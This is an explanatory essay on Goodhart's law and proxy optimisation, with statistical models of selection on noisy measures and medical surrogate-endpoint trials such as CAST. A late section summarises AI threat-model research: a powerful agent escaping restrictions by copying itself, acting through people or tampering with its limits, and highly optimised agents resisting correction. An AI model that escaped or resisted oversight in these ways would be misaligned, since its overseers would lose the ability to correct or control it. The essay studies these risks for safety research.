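# Goodhart's law and proxy optimisation for rare, hard-to-measure outcomes

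## Goodhart's law and why rare outcomes need proxies

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide to what people care about once they base decisions on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart introduced the idea in 1975 in a remark about monetary policy, and writers on education, medicine, management and machine learning have since taken it up. It is a particular problem for people trying to prevent harms that are rare, slow to appear or hidden, because they have to rely on a proxy they can observe and may not notice for years that it has stopped tracking the harm.

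A health ministry may want fewer women to die in childbirth. This outcome is its *goal*, which it wants for its own sake. Because the deaths are few and the records incomplete, the ministry tracks the share of births that take place in clinics. This share is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. A *target* is a level of the proxy that the ministry tells districts to reach, or pays them for reaching, such as 80% clinic births. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly people select or reward actions for raising the proxy. Tying salaries to the figure applies far more pressure than publishing it once a year. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) points out that the seriousness of the Goodhart problem depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy.

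Real maternal health programmes work much like this ministry. Maternal death is rare, and many related indicators are hard to measure across a population, as Tripathi, Stanton and colleagues (2015) explain in *Development and Validation of an Index to Measure the Quality...*. Programmes therefore often judge their progress by how many women use the services. The most common indicator is the share of births with a skilled attendant, which the United Nations included in its Millennium Development Goals.

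### Three wordings of the law

In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply in order to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of counting the money in an economy) that had shown the most stable relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some of the breakdown, but they could not so easily explain why it looked worst for the aggregates that the central banks had chosen.

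Goodhart said at a conference in Sydney in July 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference and published the papers in 1976, identifies Goodhart's paper on British monetary management as the first reference to the law. Goodhart calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The word "law" therefore overstates its standing. The remark describes a tendency, and whether that tendency appears in a given case has to be checked.

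Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that these regularities are genuine but depend on the institutions and policies in force while the data were accumulating, so they can change when those change. The economist Robert Lucas made a closely related argument, now known as the Lucas critique, that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so past relationships cannot predict the effects of a new policy. Steele finds Goodhart more pessimistic, because Lucas thought forecasters could address the problem by modelling people's reactions as well.

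The American psychologist Donald Campbell had meanwhile reached a similar conclusion by studying social programmes. An earlier version of his paper *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) dates from a conference in May 1974. Campbell's law, as Manheim and Garrabrant quote it, is that the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more "corruption pressures" it attracts and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt" the processes it was meant to track. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) treats the two laws as independent discoveries, with Campbell's the earlier.

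The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not from Goodhart. She was writing about the audit of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), and drew on the work of Keith Hoskin, who had applied Goodhart's remark to accountability in general.

These wordings make different claims. Goodhart's is about a relationship between two quantities. For example, districts with more clinic births used to have fewer deaths, but the pattern fades after the ministry pushes hard on clinic births, even if nobody cheats. Campbell's describes a problem of degree, and it includes damage to the service as well as to the number. Clerks may record home births as clinic births, and midwives may also drop the home visits that earn no credit. Strathern's version leaves out the second quantity and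 the degrees. Taken literally, it is too strong, because a measure can lose some of its value when it becomes a target and still be worth having.

### Four ways the link breaks

None of the three wordings explains how a proxy diverges from its goal. Scott Garrabrant proposed four mechanisms in 2017: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant gave them definitions and simple models a year later.

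*Regressional* failure comes from selecting on an imperfect measure. Write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the discrepancy between the two. Picking the cases with the highest M means picking partly for high G and partly for high ξ. Suppose inspectors visit every clinic once and the ministry rewards the ten with the best scores. Those clinics are probably good, but they probably also had a lucky day, so their scores will on average fall on a second visit. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable because every inexact measure produces it. It is often mild, since the top ten are still the best choice even if they are not as good as their scores suggest. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that optimising the proxy can become useless or harmful when ξ has a heavy tail, with extreme errors far more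 common than under a normal distribution. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the usual assumption that ξ is independent of the goal.

*Extremal* failure happens when optimisation pushes the proxy beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. In one version, the formula is too simple. It leaves out terms that only start to matter further along, just as a short stretch of a curve looks like a straight line. In the other, the formula is right for the observed range but the relationship changes beyond it, as the relationship between wind speed and height does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. For the ministry, raising the share of births in clinics from 40% to 60% might fill empty beds, while raising it from 60% to 95% might leave one midwife with four women in labour, and records from the years at 40% to 60% would contain no sign of this problem.

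In *causal* failure, the proxy was correlated with the goal without causing it, or the intervention itself breaks the link between them. Steele gives the example of wedding rings. Ring sales predict weddings a couple of months later and, less reliably, births a year or so after that, so a government worried about population growth might restrict ring sales. Couples would marry without rings, or have children without marrying. Using clinic births as a proxy carries a similar risk. If the women who already use clinics are richer, better fed and closer to a road, some of their safety comes from those advantages, and a voucher that brings a poorer woman to the clinic does not give her those advantages. The problem arises only when someone intervenes, so a researcher who just used clinic births to guess which districts were safe could go on being right. In medicine, causal failure can even lead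 to the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the proxy but makes the outcome worse.

In *adversarial* failure, other people respond to the proxy in pursuit of their own goals. The standard story, which may not be true, is that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, so some people bred cobras to kill, and the country ended up with more snakes than before. A midwife whose bonus depends on clinic births games the proxy in the same way if she records a home birth in the clinic's register.

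Goodhart returned to this mechanism almost half a century after the Sydney remark. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model a statistician who publishes a formula for predicting an outcome, and people who later manipulate their own data, at some cost, to get a more favourable prediction. In the simplest case, each person shifts an input by its weight in the formula divided by the cost of shifting it, so the most influential inputs are manipulated the most. A statistician who knows those costs can calculate the total distortion in advance and subtract it from every prediction. Lucas had left room for this kind of correction. But it requires clean historical data and a known cost of manipulation, and a ministry with an unreliable death register may have neither.

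A single scheme can suffer from all four mechanisms at once, and each needs a different repair: discounting lucky scores, stopping short of extremes, testing cause and effect by experiment, and auditing the registers. All four repairs are easier when people can observe the goal itself.

### What feedback does, and what blocks it

When people can often observe the outcome they want, that feedback helps them choose a proxy, correct it without much thought, and see when to stop optimising it. For example, a shop manager who tracks the number of visitors also sees the day's sales every evening. Within a few weeks, the manager knows whether visitor numbers are a useful proxy, how little weight to give visitors who came for the free coffee, and when another promotion would bring in more visitors but no more sales.

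Three obstacles can remove that feedback. One is that the events are so rare that chance swamps any change in their number. Maternal death is a clear example, and the problem applies even at the level of the individual midwife. Tripathi and colleagues note that obstetric complications can occur despite good care and don't always follow bad care, so a run of healthy mothers is weak evidence that a clinic is providing good care.

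Another obstacle is delay. Vaccinating newborns against hepatitis B is partly meant to prevent liver cancers that would otherwise appear decades later, after the officials who designed the programme have retired.

Finally, the outcome may be hidden or hard to define. A maternal death can go uncounted because the woman died at home and nobody registered the death, or because she died early in a pregnancy that nobody had recorded. For a goal such as "a good education", people may not agree on what to count.

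These obstacles need different remedies. Pooling data from many districts helps with rarity but not with delay, since a thousand districts have to wait as long as one. Neither more districts nor more years of data will solve concealment. If clerks everywhere miss half the deaths, a larger sample gives a more precise but still wrong estimate, and if they gradually miss more of them, mortality will seem to fall.

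### The arithmetic of rarity

Even with perfect records, rarity alone can make changes in an outcome hard to detect. A district with 10,000 births a year and 200 maternal deaths per 100,000 births would have an average of 20 deaths a year. If the deaths are independent, the annual count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. Its standard deviation is the square root of its mean, or about 4.5 deaths here, so chance alone could easily produce 16 deaths in one year and 24 in another.

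Now suppose a new programme cuts the risk by a quarter, so that the expected number of deaths falls from 20 to 15. The difference between one year's count and the next has a standard deviation of √(20 + 15), or about 5.9, which is larger than the expected drop of 5. Roughly one time in six, there would be more deaths in the programme's first year than in the year before.

More years help, but slowly. Over n years before the programme and n years after, the expected difference in deaths is 5n, and its standard deviation is √(35n). Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% "power"). To meet both standards the expected difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard deviation:

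5n = 2.8 × √(35n), which gives n = 2.8² × 35 / 25 ≈ 11.

The district therefore needs about 11 years of data before the programme and 11 after. By the same calculation, detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the proxy, the share of births in clinics, takes about 1,560 births before and as many after. The district has that many births in under two months.

Eleven years is also an optimistic figure. It assumes that clerks count every death, that deaths do not cluster in epidemics or bad winters, and that nothing else affecting mothers changes in 22 years. Where mortality is a tenth as high, the wait is ten times as long. Large effects show up much sooner. A programme that halved deaths would need between two and three years of data before it started and the same after. Eleven similar districts that adopted the programme together could pool their counts and detect the smaller effect with one year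 of data before and one year after. But no district can adjust its work from month to month by watching deaths, as the shop manager does with takings.

### The case for proxies

If the ministry distrusts its clinic-birth figures and waits for data on deaths, the delay can itself lead to deaths. Suppose the programme works, but a second district of the same size holds off for the 11 years it takes to prove this in the first. About 55 women would die there whom the programme would have saved. Proxies let people act sooner, and people who refuse to use them still have to decide what to do in the meantime, with less evidence.

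In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues against the unrestrained use of proxies but accepts that they make decisions possible when the true value is too complicated to measure. Neth also accepts that proxies distort what people value by leaving parts of it out. It is therefore unclear whether proxies are bad all things considered, and Neth asks instead under what conditions maximising one leads to bad outcomes. Neth calls it "proxy failure" when the true value eventually goes down as people maximise the proxy. In one example, a university department maximises its publication count. Its research improves at first, but later its members flood the journals with variations of the same paper, and the research gets worse while the count keeps rising.

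The early gains in this example are real, which makes the later decline hard to catch. Someone who can judge the research will notice when the decline starts, but the evidence is the same before and after for someone who sees only the count. The ministry is close to that position with maternal deaths.

Tripathi and colleagues faced this difficulty when they tried to develop a better measure than clinic attendance. They created an index of 20 things that staff should do during labour and just after birth, and tested it on observations of 1,145 deliveries in Kenya, Madagascar and Tanzania. They checked the index's accuracy by comparing its scores with performance on a much longer checklist of the same kind. They could hardly have used deaths instead, because at the district's rate of 200 per 100,000 births, 1,145 deliveries would include about two.

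## Mathematical models of selecting on an imperfect measure

Even when nobody can observe the goal, people can calculate how selecting on a proxy would affect it under stated assumptions. The usual model is M = G + ξ, where M is the proxy score, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. Suppose a health ministry has 1,000 proposals for reducing maternal deaths and enough money for one. Each proposal has a true value G, and a panel of experts gives it a score M. For simplicity, let G have a standard deviation of 1, and let G and ξ both average zero, so that a proposal with G = 0 is average. The ministry optimises the proxy by funding the proposal with the highest score.

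### Independent normal variables

The simplest case is one in which G and ξ are normal and independent of each other. Let k be the share of the variation in scores that comes from the goal:

k = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)).

Now subtract kM from G and see how the remainder relates to the score. Its covariance with M is

Cov(G − kM, M) = Var(G) − k × (Var(G) + Var(ξ)) = 0.

For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so the remainder averages zero whatever the score. The expected goal at a score of m is therefore

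E[G | M = m] = k × m.

If the goal and the discrepancy vary equally, k is a half, and on average half of any high score is error.

The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24. The panel's scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41, and the winning score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. The winner's expected true value is half that, about 2.3. A ministry that could choose directly on G would get about 3.2. The panel therefore delivers about 70% of the benefit of perfect knowledge, even though the winner's score averages twice its true value. A proposal that scores 4.6 has less than one chance in a thousand of being worse than average.

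Searching through more options increases both the benefit and the disappointment. With N options, the best score grows very slowly, roughly in line with √(2 ln N). *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper that uses ideas from physics to describe AI, notes that the real and illusory parts of the gain grow in fixed proportion. If the ministry had a million proposals instead of 1,000, the winning score would rise from 4.6 to 6.9 and the expected value of the goal from 2.3 to 3.4.

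### Shrinking the estimate

The ministry can allow for the disappointment in advance by multiplying every score by k. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each estimate towards the average. It uses Bayes' rule to combine a proposal's score with what the ministry already knew about proposals in general.

If the panel judges all the proposals equally well, shrinkage lowers the ministry's expectations without changing its choice. It can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one proposal scores 3 based on a single small pilot, so its discrepancy has a variance of 4. Another scores 1.5 after several large trials, with a variance of 0.25. The first shrinks to 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 and the second to 1.5 × 1/1.25 = 1.2, so the ministry should fund the second.

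*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper about agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes regressional failure as seemingly the easiest kind to beat ("just use Bayes!"), but adds that the necessary calculation is often too large to carry out. The ministry has a more basic difficulty. It needs to know Var(G) and Var(ξ) separately, but can estimate only their sum from the scores. If it attributes 1.6 of the total variance of 2 to the goal and 0.4 to error, it will set k at 0.8 and expect 3.7 from the winner instead of 2.3.

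A second panel would only partly help. Disagreements with the first would show how much error varies between panels. But if every panel is too easily impressed by fluent writing, the panels will agree, and the ministry can't distinguish their shared error from quality without observing G. For maternal deaths, that could take many years.

### Heavy tails

Extreme values are very rare under a normal distribution. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, note that a normal variable known to be at least 4 standard deviations above its mean has less than a 1% chance of being 5 or more above it. If quality and measurement error are both normally distributed, a very high score therefore most likely comes from moderate amounts of each, as when a good proposal also gets a lucky score.

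With heavy tails, a further one-unit increase becomes more likely as values grow. Under a power law where the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x³, a value above 4 has about a 51% chance of exceeding 5, and a value above 40 has about a 93% chance of exceeding 41. If both G and ξ have heavy tails, a very high total usually comes almost entirely from one of them, and that is usually ξ if ξ has the heavier tail.

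Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, when G and ξ are independent, the effect of raising the ministry's required score depends on their tails. If ξ has a heavy tail and G a sufficiently lighter one, the expected value of G among the options that pass eventually returns to the population average. If ξ has a light enough tail and G has no upper limit, that expected value rises without limit.

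They call the bad case "catastrophic", and one reader objected that ending up where you started is not very bad. The authors replied that they had in mind "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network completely loses an old skill while learning a new one. Independence rules out ending up worse than you started, because a better option is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one. The options that pass therefore cannot be worse on average than the population they came from.

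A few large errors are enough to do damage. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals with normal G and ξ, if a clerk mistakenly added ten points to five proposals, one of the five would almost certainly win. The ministry would in effect be choosing the best of five, and the winner's expected value would drop from 2.3 to 0.8. These mistakes are only a rough stand-in for a heavy tail, but the effect is similar. The ministry would do better to draw just 40 proposals at random and fund the one with the highest score. The expected value would then be about 1.25, because the 40 would usually include none of the five. The clerk's mistakes would lower the correlation between score and value only from 0.71 to 0.63, so the ministry would have little warning from it.

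El-Mhamdi and Hoang work through several combinations of distributions. When G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and ξ has an exponential distribution, the expected goal rises and then levels off. When ξ follows a power law, the expected goal rises, falls steeply and ends at the population average. During the fall, M and G become negatively correlated among the top scorers, because an option with a low G needs a bigger error to pass the threshold, and with a power law, the bigger the error needed, the further the option tends to overshoot.

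In this power-law case, selection can start to do harm once the selected share is about as small as the standard deviation of ξ divided by that of G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that with a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, the limit for safe selection is about the top half. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. These limits do not carry over to other distributions. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, where G also follows a power law but with a thinner tail than ξ, the harm starts only at about the top one in four million. If G has the thicker tail, the proxy becomes a better guide as selection gets stricter.

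### Four regimes

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi sort such outcomes into four regimes according to what happens as the minimum score rises towards the highest possible value, or towards infinity if scores have no upper limit.

| Regime | Correlation of M and G among top scorers | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
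| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below a level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang used "strong" for any case in which the correlation turns negative. Their example with the power-law discrepancy is strong in that sense but only weak by the later definitions, because the expected goal falls back to its average, not to its minimum.

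The normal model is benign. The following figures, for equal variances, show how far apart the two columns of the definition can move:

| Proposals selected | Expected goal | Correlation of M and G among those selected |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 1.9 | 0.30 |
| Top one in a million | 3.5 | 0.19 |

The correlation falls because the top scorers all have similar scores, while the remainder G − kM varies as much as ever. A ministry that checked only its best-scoring proposals might find that scores barely predicted results, even though selecting by score is what made the group so good. The collapse of a correlation, which is what Goodhart's original remark describes, therefore does not by itself show that optimisation has stopped helping.

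### When the goal and the discrepancy are related

Independence is convenient but often implausible. Clinics with poor care may also keep poor records, for example. Majka and El-Mhamdi allow normal G and ξ to be correlated. Writing a for Var(G), b for Var(ξ) and c for their covariance, they find that for a high threshold m

E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

The fraction is Cov(G, M) / Var(M), and the earlier derivation works unchanged with this value as k. Because Var(M) is positive, the fraction is positive whenever M and G are positively correlated. So when M and G are jointly normal and start out positively correlated, selecting harder on the proxy keeps raising the goal on average, even though their correlation among top scorers falls to zero in proportion to 1/m. If they start out negatively correlated, selecting harder lowers the goal on average, without limit.

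Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the discrepancy, which guarantees a positive correlation between the goal and the measure. Under that assumption, a negative covariance between the goal and the discrepancy increases the fraction. Good options then tend to have scores that are too low, so an option that scores highly anyway must be very good. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the fraction rises from 0.8 when the covariance is zero to 1.0 when it is −0.25. If the discrepancy varies more than the goal, a negative covariance reduces the fraction.

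Dependence between G and ξ does much more harm when the tail is heavy. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example, G has an exponential distribution with a minimum of zero, and ξ follows a power law but tends to be largest where G is smallest. A huge score is then evidence of a bad option, and selection drives the expected goal down to zero, which is the strong regime. The expected goal falls faster when the tail of ξ is lighter, because G then has to be smaller to account for an error of a given size. Doubling a high threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter if the density of ξ falls as 1/x³, and to a sixteenth if it falls as 1/x⁵. This result comes from one specially built family of distributions, so it shows that dependence can overturn the usual rule about tails, but not how often it does.

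Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that stronger selection will keep raising the expected goal either. Kwa and colleagues consider a standard normal G and a proxy that has normal errors of variance 4 when G is between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. The proxy is unbiased at every value of G and more accurate than one with the same noise on every option. But at a high threshold, far more of the options that pass are ordinary ones with large positive errors than excellent ones, which pass only if G itself exceeds the threshold. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the expected goal as 0, but it is actually 1, because the noisy options with G closest to 1 are the most likely to pass. With either limit, the expected goal stops rising, whereas with the same noise on every option it would rise indefinitely.

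El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the damage can be unlimited. They construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of G, but has its thickest tail where G is worst. Selecting on M then drives the expected value of G towards minus infinity. Checking the error's average and variance, even separately for good and bad options, would not reveal the problem.

They also simulate a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The proxy is the user's predicted satisfaction, and it underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, proxy and goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the best proxy score scored 986 on the goal, while the best available version scored 56,539. They do not offer this toy example as strong evidence about real systems, but it shows that an error about one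 feature of the world can make the gap between proxy and goal very different from random noise.

### The premises

All these results treat optimisation as keeping the options that score above a threshold. This describes the ministry's choice among finished proposals fairly well. It poorly describes what happens after the ministry announces a target, because clinics then change what they do, and economists need models of effort and pay to study that. Thomas and Kwa acknowledge that real optimisation is not simply selection. They also doubt the independence assumption, since ambitious plans are likely both to have larger effects and to be harder to judge. Some exceptions, such as formal proofs, may be easy to check even when they are very good.

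The models also assume a fixed population of options, but a strong search may reach options unlike any that people had in mind when they chose the proxy. One reader's review of Thomas and Kwa's post gives the example of smiles, which ordinarily indicate happy people but would not indicate happiness in a world full of lifeless human-looking figures with smiling faces. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that people need to validate a proxy under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide. A positive correlation in past data is only limited evidence that the proxy will work under those conditions. The paper also cautions that not every proxy becomes harmful under pressure.

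The assumption about the shape of the tail is the hardest to check. In the example of the clerk's mistakes, an auditor who inspected 100 of the 1,000 proposals at random would have a 59% chance of finding none of the five. As is normal with rare harms, the auditor would then have a good description of the ordinary errors but no data on the ones that decide the outcome.

People can at least examine the tail of the proxy, M. If M has a light tail, ξ usually does too, although heavy tails in G and ξ can occasionally cancel. Kwa and colleagues tried this with two reward models, which score text by predicting human judgements. They examined 30,000 random sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a language model, and also searched directly for very high scores. Most of the results looked light-tailed, and one set was ambiguous. But there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so they could not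 rule out a heavy tail among those they did not examine.

The proxy is even less informative when it has a ceiling, as coverage does at 100%. Because ξ = M − G, a large positive discrepancy then requires a very low G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that the danger may therefore depend less on the proxy than on whether the goal has a thicker tail on its bad side than on its good side. They call this speculative because G and ξ are no longer independent. The idea fits goals such as preventing disasters, where most years bring no harm and a few bring a great deal. But if disasters strike high and low scorers equally often, selecting high scorers leaves the risk unchanged, even when the bad tail is thick. Selection increases the risk only if something that raises the score also makes disaster more likely, and past data may contain too few disasters to show whether it does.

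### The extinction-level version

*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) applies Goodhart's law to human survival. It defines a weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" as the claim that almost any goal people might specify would lead to human extinction if pursued to the extreme. The paper takes no position on whether this is true. A quantitative version would estimate how much optimisation it takes to cause harm, and how that amount depends on the goal. The amount matters because the weak version could be true and AI could still be safe, if nobody can reach the dangerous level.

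They give a representative argument for the weak version. People cannot specify their values perfectly, and an imperfect goal gives a powerful agent reasons to take apart the surroundings humans depend on for resources to use. Restrictions on the agent will fail because it can act through people, copy itself, tamper with the restrictions or do something its designers did not foresee.

They then ask what a model would need in order to test this argument:

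- Things people care about, such as happiness, cannot be basic building blocks of the model, since the difficulty of defining them is part of the argument.
- The agent must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcome must represent extinction.
- At least one of the escape routes must exist.
- Whoever builds the model must have tried to make it reasonably accurate.

A rigorous proof also requires that experts can work out near-optimal strategies in the model. The real world meets every condition except this last one. Each condition makes a model harder to solve, and experiments might require building the dangerous systems. Kovarik and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that the risk is real but undetectable with current scientific methods.

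The model M = G + ξ is easy to solve, but it doesn't represent surroundings that could be dismantled or restrictions that could be escaped, so the heavy-tail theorems are not evidence for or against extinction. If the models people can solve are unable to represent the danger, the lack of a proof of it is not much reassurance. But the conditions come from one particular argument, and Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge that researchers might make progress by splitting the question into smaller, more manageable questions.

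Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, do prove a result about catastrophe. In their model, a designer gives an agent a fixed objective that scores outcomes, and the agent knows its environment well enough to maximise that score. Random behaviour is useless but safe, while skilful pursuit of an arbitrary objective is disastrous. To do better than the disaster, the objective must contain a minimum amount of information about what the designer wants:

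information ≥ D / p.

Here p is the largest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures the gap between a safe result and what an arbitrary objective would achieve.

Nobody has measured the numbers that determine whether this minimum is prohibitive. Suppose that safety requires a score of 0.5 on a scale where 1 is the best result, that an arbitrary objective scores about 0.01, and that p is one in a million. The formula then gives about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is less than a typical phone photograph. That is a lower bound, so the true requirement could be much larger. Marklund and colleagues envisage far more, with terabytes to describe one outcome and millions or billions of outcomes to cover. They also assume that the values of different outcomes are independent, so if you learn that one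 blackout is bad, you learn nothing about a nearly identical one. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but they still treat the groups as independent.

### A limit on optimisation

Marklund and colleagues also prove a result they call "Goldilocks' Law": under a mild condition, however little information the designer can provide, there is some objective and some moderate level of optimisation pressure that together do better than not optimising at all. The theorem does not give a method for finding that level.

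Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI should limit how far they optimise their systems. Training never makes a system satisfy its objective perfectly, because the system's capacity, the data and the computing time are all finite. The objective also never fully captures what the developers want. Some discrepancy from what they want is therefore inevitable, and its tail is unknown. Maier and colleagues think a harmful tail is the plausible default, because the discrepancy can grow in any of the many directions the objective leaves open. Since nobody can say in advance where further optimisation becomes harmful, they conclude that developers should stop early or restrict the capacity of their models. They add that highly optimised agents would tend to resist correction, which would make a mistake irreversible.

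The premise that some discrepancy is inevitable is hard to dispute, but it is not enough for the argument, because optimisation remains useful at any strength if the discrepancy is normally distributed. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that harmful tails are the default. Maier and colleagues support this claim with the theorems of El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, which cover particular families of distributions but do not establish which of them describes a real system. The mathematics therefore does not prove the claim, though it is plausible for a system that searches a huge space of strategies.

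The claim that nobody can find the turning point in advance is more convincing, especially for rare or hidden outcomes, where there is little sign that optimisation has passed it. But not knowing the turning point also makes it hard to set the limit. In the example with the clerk's mistakes, the right limit is about 40 proposals, but calculating that requires knowing that there are about five mistakes. If there were none, stopping at 40 would reduce the expected value of the winner from 2.3 to 1.5.

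*Embedded Agency* describes a way to limit error without knowing which options contain it. Suppose people are confident that some way of generating options has an average error below c, where error is never negative. If they pick at random from the best-scoring tenth of those options, the average error cannot exceed 10c, however the errors are distributed, because the total error in that tenth cannot exceed the total error in all the options. The method gives up some of the gain in return for this guarantee. It also relies on the figure for c. If most of the average error comes from a disaster that happens once in 10,000 cases, an estimate based on a few hundred ordinary cases will probably be much too low.

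## Clinical trials that measured both the proxy and the outcome

Mathematical models show what could happen when people optimise a proxy. To find out what happens with a particular proxy, researchers have to measure both the proxy and the outcome, ideally in a randomised trial. Most such trials come from medicine, where researchers call the proxy a *surrogate*, an early measurement used to judge a treatment's effect on a later or rarer outcome. Tumour shrinkage may stand in for survival, or bone density for fractures.

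### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Some heart attack survivors develop frequent premature beats, which are extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These survivors are more likely to die suddenly, though many feel no symptoms. In *Risk factors for sudden death after acute myocardial infarction*, Mukharji, Rude and colleagues followed 533 survivors for up to two years and linked ten or more premature beats an hour to later sudden death. Other studies found about a fourfold increase in mortality.

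In the 1980s, doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats very well, and widely believed they must also save lives. Earlier trials had not shown that they did, as DeMets and Friedman recall in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that more than 200,000 people a year in the United States eventually took encainide, flecainide or moricizine.

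The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in June 1987 to find out whether the drugs prevented deaths. Its patients had survived a heart attack, had at least six premature beats an hour and had few or no symptoms. Each first tried one or more of the three drugs, and only those whose premature beats fell by at least 80% could continue. By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had qualified, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The investigators then randomly assigned each of them to the drug that had worked or to a matching placebo. Because everyone in the drug group had already improved on the proxy, the trial was an unusually direct test of it.

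The investigators had planned a one-sided statistical test, which looks only for benefit. Before enrolment began, the independent board that monitored the trial's data added a threshold for harm. In September 1988 the board saw early results for two groups labelled X and Y, with 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients in one and 19 among 571 in the other. It judged these numbers too small to act on and chose not to learn which group was taking the drugs. The 19 deaths were in the drug group, but late reporting had exaggerated the gap. Once the clinics had sent in all their reports, the count for that date was 22 deaths in the drug group and 10 in the other, which would not have crossed the threshold for harm.

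By April 1989 the evidence was much stronger. Among patients assigned to encainide, flecainide or their placebos, there had been 33 sudden deaths in the drug group and 9 in the placebo group. The board stopped both drugs, although only 15% of the expected events had occurred. DeMets and Friedman give the final count, which includes eight patients whom doctors resuscitated after a cardiac arrest (seven on the drugs and one on placebo):

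| Death or cardiac arrest | Drug group (755 patients) | Placebo group (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| From arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| From other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| From other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports one-year survival of 90% on the drugs and 95% on placebo. Nonfatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so doctors who watched only for those would have had no warning of the extra deaths.

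Moricizine was chemically different and had caused no apparent excess of deaths, so the investigators continued to test it. In the original trial, everyone had taken an active drug during the initial tryout, so nobody could tell whether the drugs had caused any of the deaths in that period. In the new trial, half the patients took a placebo for the first two weeks. During those weeks, 17 patients on moricizine died suddenly, compared with 3 on placebo. For the long-term phase, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) reports 49 deaths and cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A trial that enrolled only patients who had already tolerated moricizine would have missed most of the harm.

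These results apply most directly to patients like those in the trials. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since extended them too readily to people with other heart conditions. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* adds that avoiding flecainide has led doctors to use other drugs that also have serious side effects.

### A mixed record

Other surrogates have failed in similar ways. Fleming and DeMets describe six trials of quinidine, a drug that helps keep the heart in its normal rhythm after treatment for atrial fibrillation. After a year, 50% of patients who took it still had a normal rhythm, compared with 25% of those who did not, but mortality was 2.9% with the drug and 0.8% without it. Milrinone improved heart output and exercise capacity, yet 29% of patients on it died, compared with 23% on placebo. Across 50 trials of treatments to lower cholesterol,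 deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and overall mortality rose by 1%.

Fleming and DeMets chose these cases as a warning, so the cases do not show how often surrogates fail. Their article also includes successes. In a Scandinavian trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30%. Low-dose diuretics lowered blood pressure and also prevented strokes and heart attacks.

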